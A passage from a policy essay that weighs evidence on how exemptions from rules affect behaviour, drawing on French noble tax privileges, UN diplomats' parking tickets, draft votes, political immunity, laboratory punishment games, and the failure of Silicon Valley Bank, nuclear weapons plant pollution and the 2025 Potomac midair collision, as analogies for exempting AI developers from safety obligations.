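An episode from 1355 supports her. With an English attack imminent, the Estates General offered money on condition that they meet regularly, take part in government and control how the tax was collected and spent. This was more control than the English Parliament had at the time. They also wanted nobles to pay more than wealthy commoners. The agreement failed because nobles did not comply, more than eighty years before Charles VII made the taille permanent. French deputies also often came without full authority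 to commit their home districts, so the king might win a grant from the assembly and then have to bargain for it again locally. The assembly worked so badly that even taxing the nobles might not have saved it.

War is another part of the explanation. Charles VII was fighting to recover his kingdom, and the permanent army he formed in the 1440s made it more dangerous to resist the next tax. England's kings also fought many wars, but the sea protected them from most invaders and made a large standing army at home harder to justify. Administration mattered too, because England's crown had courts and officials throughout the country that helped it enforce Parliament's decisions, whereas French kings ruled a collection of provinces with different laws and privileges.

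Those differences between provinces offer a limited test of Tocqueville's theory. According to Saylor Academy, the taille was a tax on persons in some provinces and on land in others, where nobles had to pay it on land classed as non-noble. The distinction was valuable enough that nobles and taxpayers in Provence fought over it for about three centuries, as Blaufarb describes in *The Politics of Fiscal Privilege in Provence, 1530s-1830s*.

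Around a third of French territory also kept provincial estates, which bargained with the crown over taxes, according to Broadstreet's *When does local representation matter?*. Exemption from one tax was evidently compatible with a regional assembly, especially one that could also bargain over other taxes and local privileges. Burgundy's nobles were personally exempt from the taille, yet its estates met until the Revolution. The estates of Languedoc, where nobles paid the taille on any non-noble land they owned, lasted just as long.

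### Exemption and consent

The French nobility stayed exempt from the taille and let the crown collect it without the estates' consent. The second probably did the nobility more damage, though Tocqueville treats the two as one. If nobles had kept the power to refuse the king a tax on commoners, they could have bargained with him even while paying nothing themselves. Without that power, they depended on his willingness to respect their privileges, and from 1695 he taxed them anyway.

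The nobility's isolation from other taxpayers also hurt it. The Cato Institute's *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* describes research on the lists of grievances from 1789, which found that commoners in more heavily taxed areas sent more complaints about taxes. Nobles also complained about taxes, but their complaints did not follow this pattern, as one would expect if the two groups had less in common to defend. Many of the complaints concerned unequal treatment as well as the amount owed. In August 1789 the new National Assembly abolished the nobility's tax privileges. Tocqueville's link between unequal taxes and hostility among the classes is therefore better supported than his claim that a single concession explains the following three centuries.

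A comparison of England and France alone cannot show how much the exemption mattered, because the two countries differed in more than whether nobles paid the main direct tax. They also differed in the strength of the early crown, the reach of royal courts, the threat of invasion and the authority of deputies. Any of these differences could help explain why only England's assembly survived.

Comparing France with other countries helps a little. Broadstreet's *Medieval Institutions* notes that Castile also had an exempt nobility and no assembly that represented the whole kingdom, which fits Tocqueville's theory. Poland is harder to reconcile with it. In 1374 its king promised the nobles that they would pay only a small fixed land tax unless they agreed to more. They later dominated a powerful national assembly and, from 1573, elected their kings. Polish nobles had both an exemption and considerable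 control over the crown, because the promise that relieved them of most taxes also required the king to get their consent for any increase. Later, a single member could easily block the assembly, which struggled to fund an army as a result, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country among themselves.

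## Do people behave differently when a rule does not bind them?

Smaller settings allow cleaner comparisons than the one between France and England. Researchers have studied diplomats who could ignore parking fines, legislators whose sons might be drafted, politicians who cannot easily be prosecuted, and players in laboratory games with unequal power to punish one another. In most of these settings, people on average acted more selfishly when they were exempt from a rule or its burdens. But many individuals followed the rule anyway, and unequal power did not always harm the group.

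### Diplomats' parking tickets

Diplomats at the United Nations and their families have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States. Until late 2002, New York could ticket diplomats' cars but could not make them pay. Diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid between November 1997 and the end of 2002, with fines totaling over $18 million.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries. Since none of the diplomats faced a penalty, differences in enforcement could not explain why some left more tickets unpaid than others. Parking was also similarly scarce for most of them, because 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN. Kuwait's nine diplomats each averaged 249 unpaid tickets a year, which saved them about $13,700 each at the usual fine of $55. Diplomats from 22 countries left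 almost no tickets unpaid.

Norway, Sweden and Japan were among those 22. In general, diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. In the researchers' statistical model, a country with Norway's corruption score would have about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than one with Nigeria's. But the simple correlation between the score and unpaid tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, so the score alone accounts for about 3% of the variation between countries. Kuwait scored as less corrupt than average, while Colombia and Ecuador scored as more corrupt but had practically no unpaid tickets.

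In October 2002 the State Department let New York City take the diplomatic plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city made examples of 30 countries. Unpaid tickets fell from 0.90 per diplomat per month to 0.02, a drop of about 98%. Some diplomats may have started paying their fines instead of parking legally. But estimates that include paid tickets still imply that the monthly rate fell by roughly 94%, after adjusting for the shorter period of data following the crackdown, so most of the change was in how diplomats parked. They kept their legal immunity throughout, but the city could now withdraw a privilege without prosecuting anyone.

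This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and tickets had already fallen once, after the attacks of September 2001. But the second fall was so large, and coincided so closely with enforcement, that enforcement is by far the most likely cause. The differences between countries are harder to interpret, because some diplomats may have feared consequences at home. Fisman and Miguel found little evidence of this. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, and diplomats who got tickets early in their posting did not leave New York sooner than others.

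Diplomats also left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed. The article's text gives the increase as 8.4% a month, but its table measures time in logarithms, which implies a much slower rise of about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles. For a country with Norway's corruption score, the equivalent figure is about 11%, though from a very low starting point. The researchers took this as a sign that the lack of enforcement partly eroded good habits. But the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record. The evidence that people learn to exploit an exemption is therefore much weaker than the evidence that enforcement stops them.

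Some of the parking violations put other people at risk, as breaches of a safety obligation can. Blocking a fire hydrant accounted for 7% of the tickets, and diplomats from more corrupt countries also committed this violation more often.

### Legislators with draft-age sons

The diplomats were ignoring rules that other people had made. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) examines whether people who make the rules vote differently when a law will affect their own families. It compares votes on conscription in the US Congress during the two World Wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War between members who had sons of draft age and members who had only daughters of that age. Since the sex of a child is close to random, the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

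The researchers collected family details for 2,287 legislators and classified 140 votes between 1917 and 1974 as for or against conscription. Their main test uses 103 of these votes and the 1,427 legislators who had a child of draft age at the time. Legislators supported conscription in 58% of their votes overall, and having a draft-age son lowered the figure by 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, so a fairly small danger, or the trouble of helping a son avoid it, evidently changed some votes.

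The upper age limit for the draft provides another test. Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher if the son was just over the limit than if he was just under it. Daughters' ages made no such difference. McGuirk and colleagues also followed the same legislators over time and found that, one year after a legislator's youngest son passed the limit, support had risen by about 12.5 points compared with legislators whose youngest child was a daughter. This timing suggests self-interest, because parents who opposed the draft after learning what it did to families should have gone on opposing it. However, the 12.5-point estimate is only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

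The researchers had to decide what each vote meant, and they left out 92 of the 232 draft votes in the sessions they studied because their meaning was too ambiguous. For instance, a proposal to exempt some group of men might free a legislator's son or, if he did not qualify, make the army more likely to take him. A second method, which classified each vote by how prominent hawks and doves had voted, gave similar results overall, but some estimates for the ambiguous votes alone were not statistically significant. The researchers also checked votes unrelated to the draft and found no difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters.

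These findings partly support Madison's argument that legislators make better laws when they have to live under them. Legislators gave a law's burden more weight when it might fall on their own children, but this did not always bring them closer to public opinion. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election.

McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had been exposed to the draft in this way, 30 of the 88 roll-call votes with a majority for conscription would have gone the other way, including the defeat of a 1970 attempt to end the draft. This is an extrapolation, and whether the results would have been better depends on the war. In August 1941, less than four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the House extended draftees' service by a single vote. If a few more members had been parents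 worried about the draft, the extension could have failed and much of the army could have been sent home.

### Immunity for politicians

Many constitutions limit the arrest or prosecution of politicians in office. Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2020), in *Immunity*, measured how much protection 90 countries give to heads of government, ministers and legislators. They found more corruption in countries with stronger immunity, after controlling for the standard causes of corruption.

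In a 2013 version of the paper, Reddy and colleagues explained why immunity could have either effect. It protects honest politicians from charges that rivals bring for political reasons. It also makes bribes safer to take, and so may attract dishonest people to politics. Using data from 73 democracies, they found that stronger immunity went with more corruption where the courts were independent, but the relationship was ambiguous where the legal system was weak and open to political pressure. This pattern is plausible, because immunity may be all that keeps an opposition leader out of prison in a country whose government controls the prosecutors. It also suggests that an exemption is easier to defend when the overseer is untrustworthy.

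Neither version rests on anything as close to random as the sex of a child. Politicians usually write their own immunity rules, and corrupt politicians have more reason to make the protection strong, so corruption may cause immunity as well as the reverse. Scandals can also weaken immunity. In 1993, during a huge corruption scandal, Italy's parliament gave up the power to block criminal investigations of its members. A researcher studying Italy shortly afterwards would have found weak immunity alongside widespread corruption. An older influence, such as colonial history, could also have shaped both a country's constitution and its politics.

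The 2020 article also uses instrumental variables, a method that tries to separate cause from effect by finding a third factor that affects immunity but could affect corruption only through immunity. The second condition is hard to verify for something as deeply rooted as a constitution. Corruption and immunity are also hard to measure. The usual comparisons of corruption across countries rely heavily on opinion surveys, and a parliament with strong immunity on paper may routinely lift it when a prosecutor asks. The finding fits the idea that politicians behave worse when prosecutors cannot reach them, but it would be weak evidence without the evidence from parking tickets.

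### Experiments with unequal punishment

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign who has power over whom. They often use a public-goods game, in which each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. Players then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

Suppose four players each start with 20 tokens, and each token put into a shared fund returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps his tokens while the others contribute everything, he ends with 44 and they end with 24 each, so he gains 12 by free riding. A player who can remove two tokens from him for every one she spends must spend 6 to cancel that gain, while a stronger player who can remove five must spend only 2.4.

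Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, tested what happens when one player in a group of four is stronger in this way. They compared four versions of the game with unequal power and two with equal power. They saw reasons to expect that unequal power could either help or hurt cooperation. A strong player might enforce cooperation alone, and the others would know whom to rely on. But a strong player has less to fear from the others and might stop contributing, which could lead the others to stop too.

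Groups with unequal power cooperated as well as equal groups, once the researchers controlled for the average power to punish. Strong players punished more and earned more than weak ones but contributed similar amounts. This is evidence against the idea that people who are harder to punish will exploit the rest. The result may be fragile, because in an earlier working paper on a similar experiment, Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones, although cooperation in the unequal groups still did not collapse.

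The strong players were not exempt, because the weak ones could still punish them at a higher price. Another experiment made a minority of players fully immune to punishment. The immune players gradually learned to contribute less, even though the people around them were contributing a lot. Many immune players also kept punishing others for free riding.

Hoeft and Mill gave one player in each group the power to punish. They defined abuse as using that power for personal gain and found that it was common, however much power the punisher had and whether or not contributions were visible. This setup is a closer parallel to a government agency that exempts itself from the safety rules it enforces on others.

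There is nevertheless a case for giving enforcers some protection from retaliation. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) note in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that in many two-player games, players who punish end up with less than those who do not. They question whether punishment promotes cooperation when the other player can retaliate. Somebody who is hard to retaliate against can enforce a rule at less risk. Other experimenters have found that groups tacitly leave punishment to their strongest member, and that this supports cooperation better than equal power does.

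A group can also have trouble because its members' interests are unequal. Reuben and Riedl (2007) studied groups in which some members gain enough from the common fund to contribute without any threat of punishment, like the large developer in Olson's argument. Punishment was less effective in these groups than in ordinary ones. Players aimed it less at the worst free riders, and punished players increased their contributions by less. No one in this experiment was exempt from punishment, so the results don't show the effect of immunity.

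Laboratory games usually involve small sums and strangers who never meet again, so they are better evidence that an effect can occur than of how large it would be among governments or companies.

### Whose behaviour changed?

| Evidence | Comparison | Main result | What it mainly concerns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisman and Miguel | UN diplomats from 149 countries, before and after the 2002 crackdown | Unpaid tickets fell by about 98% | Exempt people's own conduct | No control group for the crackdown |
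| McGuirk and colleagues | 1,427 legislators with draft-age sons or daughters | Sons lowered support for conscription by 7–11 points | How people make rules | Researchers had to interpret the votes |
| Reddy and colleagues | 90 countries with different levels of immunity | More corruption where immunity was stronger | Exempt people's conduct, and perhaps who seeks office | Corruption may itself cause immunity |
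| Nikiforakis and colleagues | Groups of four with equal or unequal power to punish | Both kinds of group cooperated equally well | How the rest of the group responds | Strong players were not fully exempt |

The best evidence is on the conduct of exempt people, and even that mostly concerns averages. Norway's diplomats in New York, who were exempt from parking fines, got almost no parking tickets, while Kuwait's got thousands. A legislature that wanted to exempt only those who would behave well anyway might struggle to identify them. A country's corruption score was a poor predictor of how its diplomats parked, and a company's reputation may be an equally poor predictor of how it would treat a safety obligation that no longer applied to it.

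The draft votes are direct evidence of the loss of voice that Madison and Hirschman worried about, but only for one kind of law. They show how legislators reacted to a personal burden. Hirschman's argument also requires legislators to notice and fix faults in a rule, and a legislator who votes against conscription to protect a son has not necessarily improved the law.

Much less evidence supports unravelling, in which one exemption leads others to stop complying. The study of diplomats did not measure whether seeing diplomats go unpunished led ordinary New Yorkers to park illegally more often. In the experiment with immune players, the rest of the group kept contributing, probably because others could still punish them. The result is therefore weak evidence about voluntary AI safety frameworks, which nobody enforces.

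### From individuals to companies and agencies

None of these researchers studied companies, and there are reasons to expect companies to react both more and less strongly than individuals do. Many diplomats apparently obeyed parking rules out of habit or conscience. A company's managers and engineers have consciences too, but they face competitive pressure that the diplomats did not, since diplomatic missions don't win customers from one another by parking illegally. The cost advantage of skipping precautions could make an exemption more tempting for a company than it was for the average diplomat.

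However, a company exempt from one rule usually still has other reasons to be careful. Its customers can leave, people it has injured can sue, and its insurer can raise the premium. The diplomats had almost none of these reasons. Companies also keep records and assign responsibility for compliance, so one employee's willingness to break a rule may not change what the company does.

Government agencies are somewhat closer to the parking study, because the diplomats were public officials and a fifth of the violations involved cars that belonged to the mission itself. A former New York commissioner who dealt with the missions in the 1980s told Fisman and Miguel that the missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for tickets. Internal discipline therefore did little to make up for the lack of outside enforcement, which is a reason for caution when an agency proposes to supervise its own use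 of AI.

The draft votes suggest a similar caution about waivers, because the official who grants one seldom bears the risk. Homeland Security's chief AI officer, for example, is unlikely to be a target of an improper surveillance programme. This is only an analogy, since career officials and elected legislators answer to different people. An official may also refuse a waiver for fear of blame if something goes wrong.

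It therefore seems reasonable to expect organisations to take less care on average when a safety obligation does not bind them, but the size of the effect could be very different. Case histories of exempt banks and weapons plants offer more direct evidence about organisations, but lack the large samples. The 98% fall in New York also depended on how easy the rule was to enforce and obey. A police officer could see a badly parked car from the street, and a diplomat could comply the same day by parking somewhere else. An inspector cannot see from outside whether an AI developer skipped a test, and the developer may need months to build the required safeguards. Ending an exemption for AI developers would probably change their conduct less, and more slowly, unless inspectors also gained access to their records and systems.

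## What happened when banks, weapons plants and military aircraft were exempted from safety rules?

The United States has exempted mid-sized banks, nuclear weapons plants and military aircraft from safety rules that apply to similar organisations. One of the banks collapsed, the weapons plants contaminated land and water, and an Army helicopter collided with an airliner. Each disaster had other causes, and the exemption mattered much more in some than in others.

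### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which led to stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. They also had to take regular stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. These rules protect people other than a bank's owners, because when a large bank fails, it can hurt depositors, other banks and taxpayers.

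In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks from at least some of these duties. Supporters argued that rules meant for the largest Wall Street banks burdened regional lenders whose failure would not threaten the financial system. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had asked the Senate for a higher threshold and described his bank as low-risk.

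The law let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. But in its "tailoring rule" of October 2019, the Federal Reserve put most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion in its lightest category for large banks. It would test them every two years instead of every year. It also freed most of them from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the money it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress.

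SVB, which mostly served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Because the Federal Reserve averaged a bank's assets over four quarters, SVB did not enter even the lightest category until 2021, and its first official stress test would have come in 2024. Supervisors could still examine the bank's books, and when SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as comparable banks. But the supervisors had lost some standard measurements and limits, so they had to persuade SVB's managers that the bank was in danger when they might otherwise have cited a broken rule.

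SVB was in danger because it had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% interest, and the rate on new bonds then rises to 4%. The market price of the old bond falls to about $80. The bank loses nothing if it can wait ten years for its $100, but loses $20 if it has to sell now because depositors want their money back. By the end of 2022 SVB had about $15 billion of such paper losses on bonds it planned to keep, and only about $16 billion of shareholders' money.

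On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Together these withdrawals and requests came to more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits. California closed the bank on 10 March. The federal government guaranteed every deposit, which cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion, and recovered much of this through a special charge on other banks.

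Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, then led a review of the central bank's conduct. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), he called SVB's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and said that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve also concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable SVB became as it grew.

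Barr also criticized the looser rules and a change in supervisors' attitudes. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, he blamed "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" in his letter for reducing standards and impeding supervision. The blog calls the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous", which is fair, since it is hard to measure how much a change in attitude slowed supervision.

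The review concluded that, without the exemption, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It estimated that SVB would have missed the old liquidity requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and about 17% in February 2023. The old rule would have forced SVB either to hold more cash or to admit a breach months before the run. It would not have made SVB safe from a run that large and fast, because the ratio assumes that depositors withdraw far less than four-fifths of their money, and over a month rather than two days.

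Critics of the review thought it blamed the exemption too much. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, accepted in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* that SVB's managers and supervisors had failed. But it argued that the third main cause was inflation and the central bank's own rapid tightening of credit, and that the 2018 law was not to blame.

Several facts support the critics. Even the strictest capital rules at the time did not count paper losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold to maturity, and most of SVB's losses were on such bonds. The 2022 stress test assumed a recession with falling interest rates, so SVB might well have passed it. Most of the other banks that Congress exempted in 2018 also survived the same rise in rates. Barr also had an interest in the question, because he had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act as a Treasury official.

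But rising interest rates are a poor alternative explanation to the exemption, because safety margins are meant to let banks survive such changes. The exemption probably reduced SVB's margin and delayed warnings about a bank that its managers had already put in danger. The Federal Reserve is also partly responsible, because Congress had allowed it to keep the stricter rules for banks of SVB's eventual size. As SVB's growth shows, an organisation can outgrow the reason for its exemption faster than officials apply the stricter rules, which is a risk with any size threshold, including those in AI law.

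### Nuclear weapons plants

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 requires anyone who stores or disposes of hazardous waste to get a permit, keep records and admit federal or state inspectors. Private companies that operate nuclear reactors have also needed a government licence since the 1950s.

The US government believed that the plants making its nuclear weapons didn't need outside safety rules or outside inspectors. Contractors ran the plants for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both wrote the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them. The main reasons for this arrangement were secrecy and expertise. Records of a plant's waste could help a foreign government estimate how many bombs the plant made, and few people outside the programme understood the work.

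In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, so it gave oversight of civilian reactors to an independent regulator. It left the weapons plants with the part of the Atomic Energy Commission that became the Department of Energy in 1977, so the conflict of interest remained at the plants.

State officials therefore had little power to inspect these plants, and people who lived nearby depended on what the department chose to tell them. For example, the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to prepare lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, the department disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of it. Some of the mercury had gone into a creek that runs through the town.

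Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the Secretary of Energy, Donald Hodel. The Department of Energy argued that the waste law did not apply to Y-12 because applying it there would conflict with the Atomic Energy Act. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the plant had to obey the waste law for its non-radioactive hazardous waste. He also found that the plant was discharging pollutants without the permits that the Clean Water Act requires.

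The waste law already allowed exemptions for national security. The president can exempt a federal facility for up to a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest" of the United States, and must report every exemption to Congress. The department had in effect claimed a permanent exemption without asking the president for a temporary one.

States still had trouble punishing violations. Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from Fernald, a plant near Cincinnati that processed uranium for weapons. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of the waste and water laws. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies under the waste law. The Act also required the department to write plans for treating waste that was both hazardous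 and radioactive, and to submit them to regulators for approval.

The clean-up will probably last for most of this century. The department's environmental liability, which is the estimated cost of the remaining work, was about $515 billion in 2021, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Most of this comes from nuclear weapons production and some from civilian research. Between 2011 and 2017 the department's clean-up office spent about $40 billion, yet the liability for its sites rose from $163 billion to $268 billion. New cost estimates for difficult jobs, especially at the Hanford plutonium site in Washington State, can change the total by tens of billions of dollars.

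The exemption explains at most part of that sum. The wartime programme began in a race to build a bomb before Germany did, and the Cold War kept up the pressure to produce. Many private factories also dumped toxic waste at the time. For most of the plants' history, the United States had no federal hazardous waste law to exempt them from.

| Period | Rules for private industry | Were the weapons plants bound? | Example |
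|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1953 | Few rules on hazardous or radioactive waste | No, but there was little to be exempt from | Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine |
| 1954–1975 | Licences for nuclear plants; federal water pollution permits from 1972 | Not by the licensing rules | Y-12 lost most of its mercury |
| 1976–1983 | Federal hazardous waste law as well | The department said no | Y-12 operated without a hazardous waste permit |
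| 1984–1992 | The same | Yes, but states could not collect fines for past violations | Ohio sued over Fernald |
| After October 1992 | The same | Yes, and states could fine them under the waste law | States enforced clean-up plans |

The exemption therefore cannot explain the earliest pollution, and it only partly explains the mercury at Y-12. It better explains why bad practices lasted so long. Hanford's engineers built the first tanks for liquid radioactive waste in 1943 with a single steel wall, partly because they were short of time and materials. But workers kept adding waste to single-walled tanks until 1980, and wartime haste cannot explain the 35 years of use after the war ended. The department now assumes that 67 of the 149 single-walled tanks have leaked.

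Secrecy is harder to separate from the exemption because the government used secrecy to justify keeping inspectors out, and without inspectors it could keep secrets that had little to do with national security. *LEAF v. Hodel* helps to separate the two, since Y-12 had to follow the waste law after the ruling but remained a secret weapons plant. That arrangement lasted, so secrecy alone had not made outside rules impossible.

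In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Investigators could build this case because the environmental laws now applied to the plant. But some of the crimes took place after the 1984 ruling, so the legal duty did not make the contractor comply until someone enforced it.

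The record of a licensed plant also weakens the case against the exemption. A private company ran the plant at West Valley, New York, which separated plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel between 1966 and 1972. It left behind about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid and a clean-up that has cost taxpayers billions of dollars. However, the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the licence, also wanted the industry to grow.

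The US Navy's reactors are exempt from civilian licensing and equally secret, yet the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, imposed unusually strict training and inspections. The Navy has also asked civilian regulators to review its designs, although it does not need their approval. An exempt organisation can evidently be careful if its leaders insist on it, but public safety then depends on who those leaders are.

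### Military aircraft near Washington

Since January 2020, aircraft in the busiest American airspace have had to use a system called ADS-B Out to broadcast their position, which they get from satellites. Air traffic controllers receive the signal, and so can pilots whose aircraft have a separate system, ADS-B In, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require.

The FAA exempts government aircraft on sensitive missions, such as those for defence or intelligence, from broadcasting their location. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* explains that anyone with the right equipment can pick up these broadcasts, which could reveal where an official was travelling or which secret sites a helicopter visited. This is a sound reason to exempt some flights. But the scope of the exemption depends on what counts as "sensitive", and the Pentagon applied the word to training flights as well.

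On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River while its pilot took a yearly test with night vision goggles. The Pentagon considered the flight sensitive because of its route and landing sites, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

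Without the broadcast, controllers could still see the helicopter on radar, because its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals, gave them its position and speed. The authorities mostly lost information for use after a flight. Airliners near Washington often received automatic warnings about helicopters, and Homendy explains that working out months later which aircraft caused a warning can be difficult, particularly if it was not broadcasting.

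The exemption may also have hidden a fault. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew appear to have switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast, although Army procedures prohibited changing modes in flight. The transponder broadcast nothing because its settings were wrong. Investigators found no broadcasts from this helicopter since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, and they found similar errors on several other helicopters in the same battalion. The Army did not regularly check the settings. An airliner that failed to broadcast for 21 months would probably have attracted attention, but these helicopters were often allowed to fly without broadcasting.

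NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision* reports that the broadcast was off because of security concerns. The exemption allowed this, but the board's evidence suggests that for the last eight minutes the crew wanted to broadcast and could not.

The helicopter hit an American Airlines jet about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, where the jet was about to land, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The board said that the missing broadcast "did not contribute to this accident". Radar was already tracking the helicopter, so the controller's alarm would have sounded at about the same time even with the broadcast. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its crew would not have received the signal.

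The main cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable*, was that a helicopter route ran close to a runway approach without procedures to keep the aircraft apart. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. The helicopter and the jet collided at about 278 feet. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which is difficult at night against city lights. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and a brief radio transmission from the helicopter blocked his instruction to pass behind the jet.

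The FAA had plenty of warning. Its data showed 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. Controllers had proposed moving the route after a near collision in 2013, but their superiors did not act. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also criticises the Army for not monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high.

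The board estimated how much warning the pilots could have had with different equipment:

| Equipment | First warning before the collision |
|---|---|
| The jet's existing warning system | 19 seconds |
| A newer warning system on the jet, with no broadcast from the helicopter | About 27 seconds |
| Traffic alerts on the jet based on ADS-B In | 59 seconds |
| The traffic display available on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 seconds, but the crew probably were not watching it |

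The last two rows show the value of receiving position data, which the FAA did not require of either aircraft. In comments on a later bill, the NTSB noted that its probable cause statement included the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations, including one for ADS-B In. This was a missing obligation rather than an exemption, because the gap applied to airlines as well as the Army.

Congress nevertheless focused on both the broadcasting exemption and ADS-B In. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that would have required ADS-B In and narrowed the military exemption. The annual defence law for 2026 exempted some military aircraft from the technology, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). Homendy told senators in February that the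 crash "wouldn't have occurred" if Cruz's bill had been law. Her claim need not conflict with the board's finding on the missing broadcast, because the bill would also have put a receiver in the jet. But it was stronger than the board's wording, which was that better information "could have enabled" the crew to act earlier.

The Pentagon had supported the ROTOR Act but withdrew its support the day before the House voted, citing costs and risks to operational security. The sponsors replied that the bill still made exceptions for certain classified flights. Sam Graves, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, objected that Congress should not limit aviation to one technology, as AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports. The bill received 264 votes to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under the fast procedure that House leaders had chosen.

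Graves and his colleagues on the transportation and armed services committees had a broader bill, the ALERT Act. An early version required only that some aircraft carry equipment "capable" of receiving broadcasts, and the safety board complained that the bill did not require anyone to use the equipment. Homendy supported an amended version, which would have the FAA set standards and deadlines and would require collision-prevention technology on other non-military aircraft by the end of 2031, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*. The airline pilots' union still objected that the amended bill did not require ADS-B In. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026).

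On 17 November 2026 negotiators agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on any civilian aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the armed services committees were still negotiating the military's obligations. Cantwell said that day that "we do not have a deal on the military provisions", and the negotiators had no bill text to show, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*.

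The military provisions were still unfinished in early December, when the Army postponed the training flights it had planned to resume near the airport that month (AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*), so the exemption remained in force nearly two years after the collision. The FAA had dealt with some of the more important causes of the collision without changing the exemption, by closing the dangerous part of the helicopter route and barring controllers near the airport from relying only on pilots to see and avoid one another.

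### What the cases have in common

In every case, an overseer had evidence of the danger and did not act on it in time. The Federal Reserve had issued 31 warnings to SVB, the Department of Energy knew that its tanks were leaking, and the FAA had a record of close calls. This supports those who blame poor management and slow officials more than the exemptions. But overseers often miss things, which is a reason to have more than one, or to have fixed limits that do not depend on an official's judgement. The banking exemption removed some fixed limits, and the exemption for weapons plants kept out other overseers.

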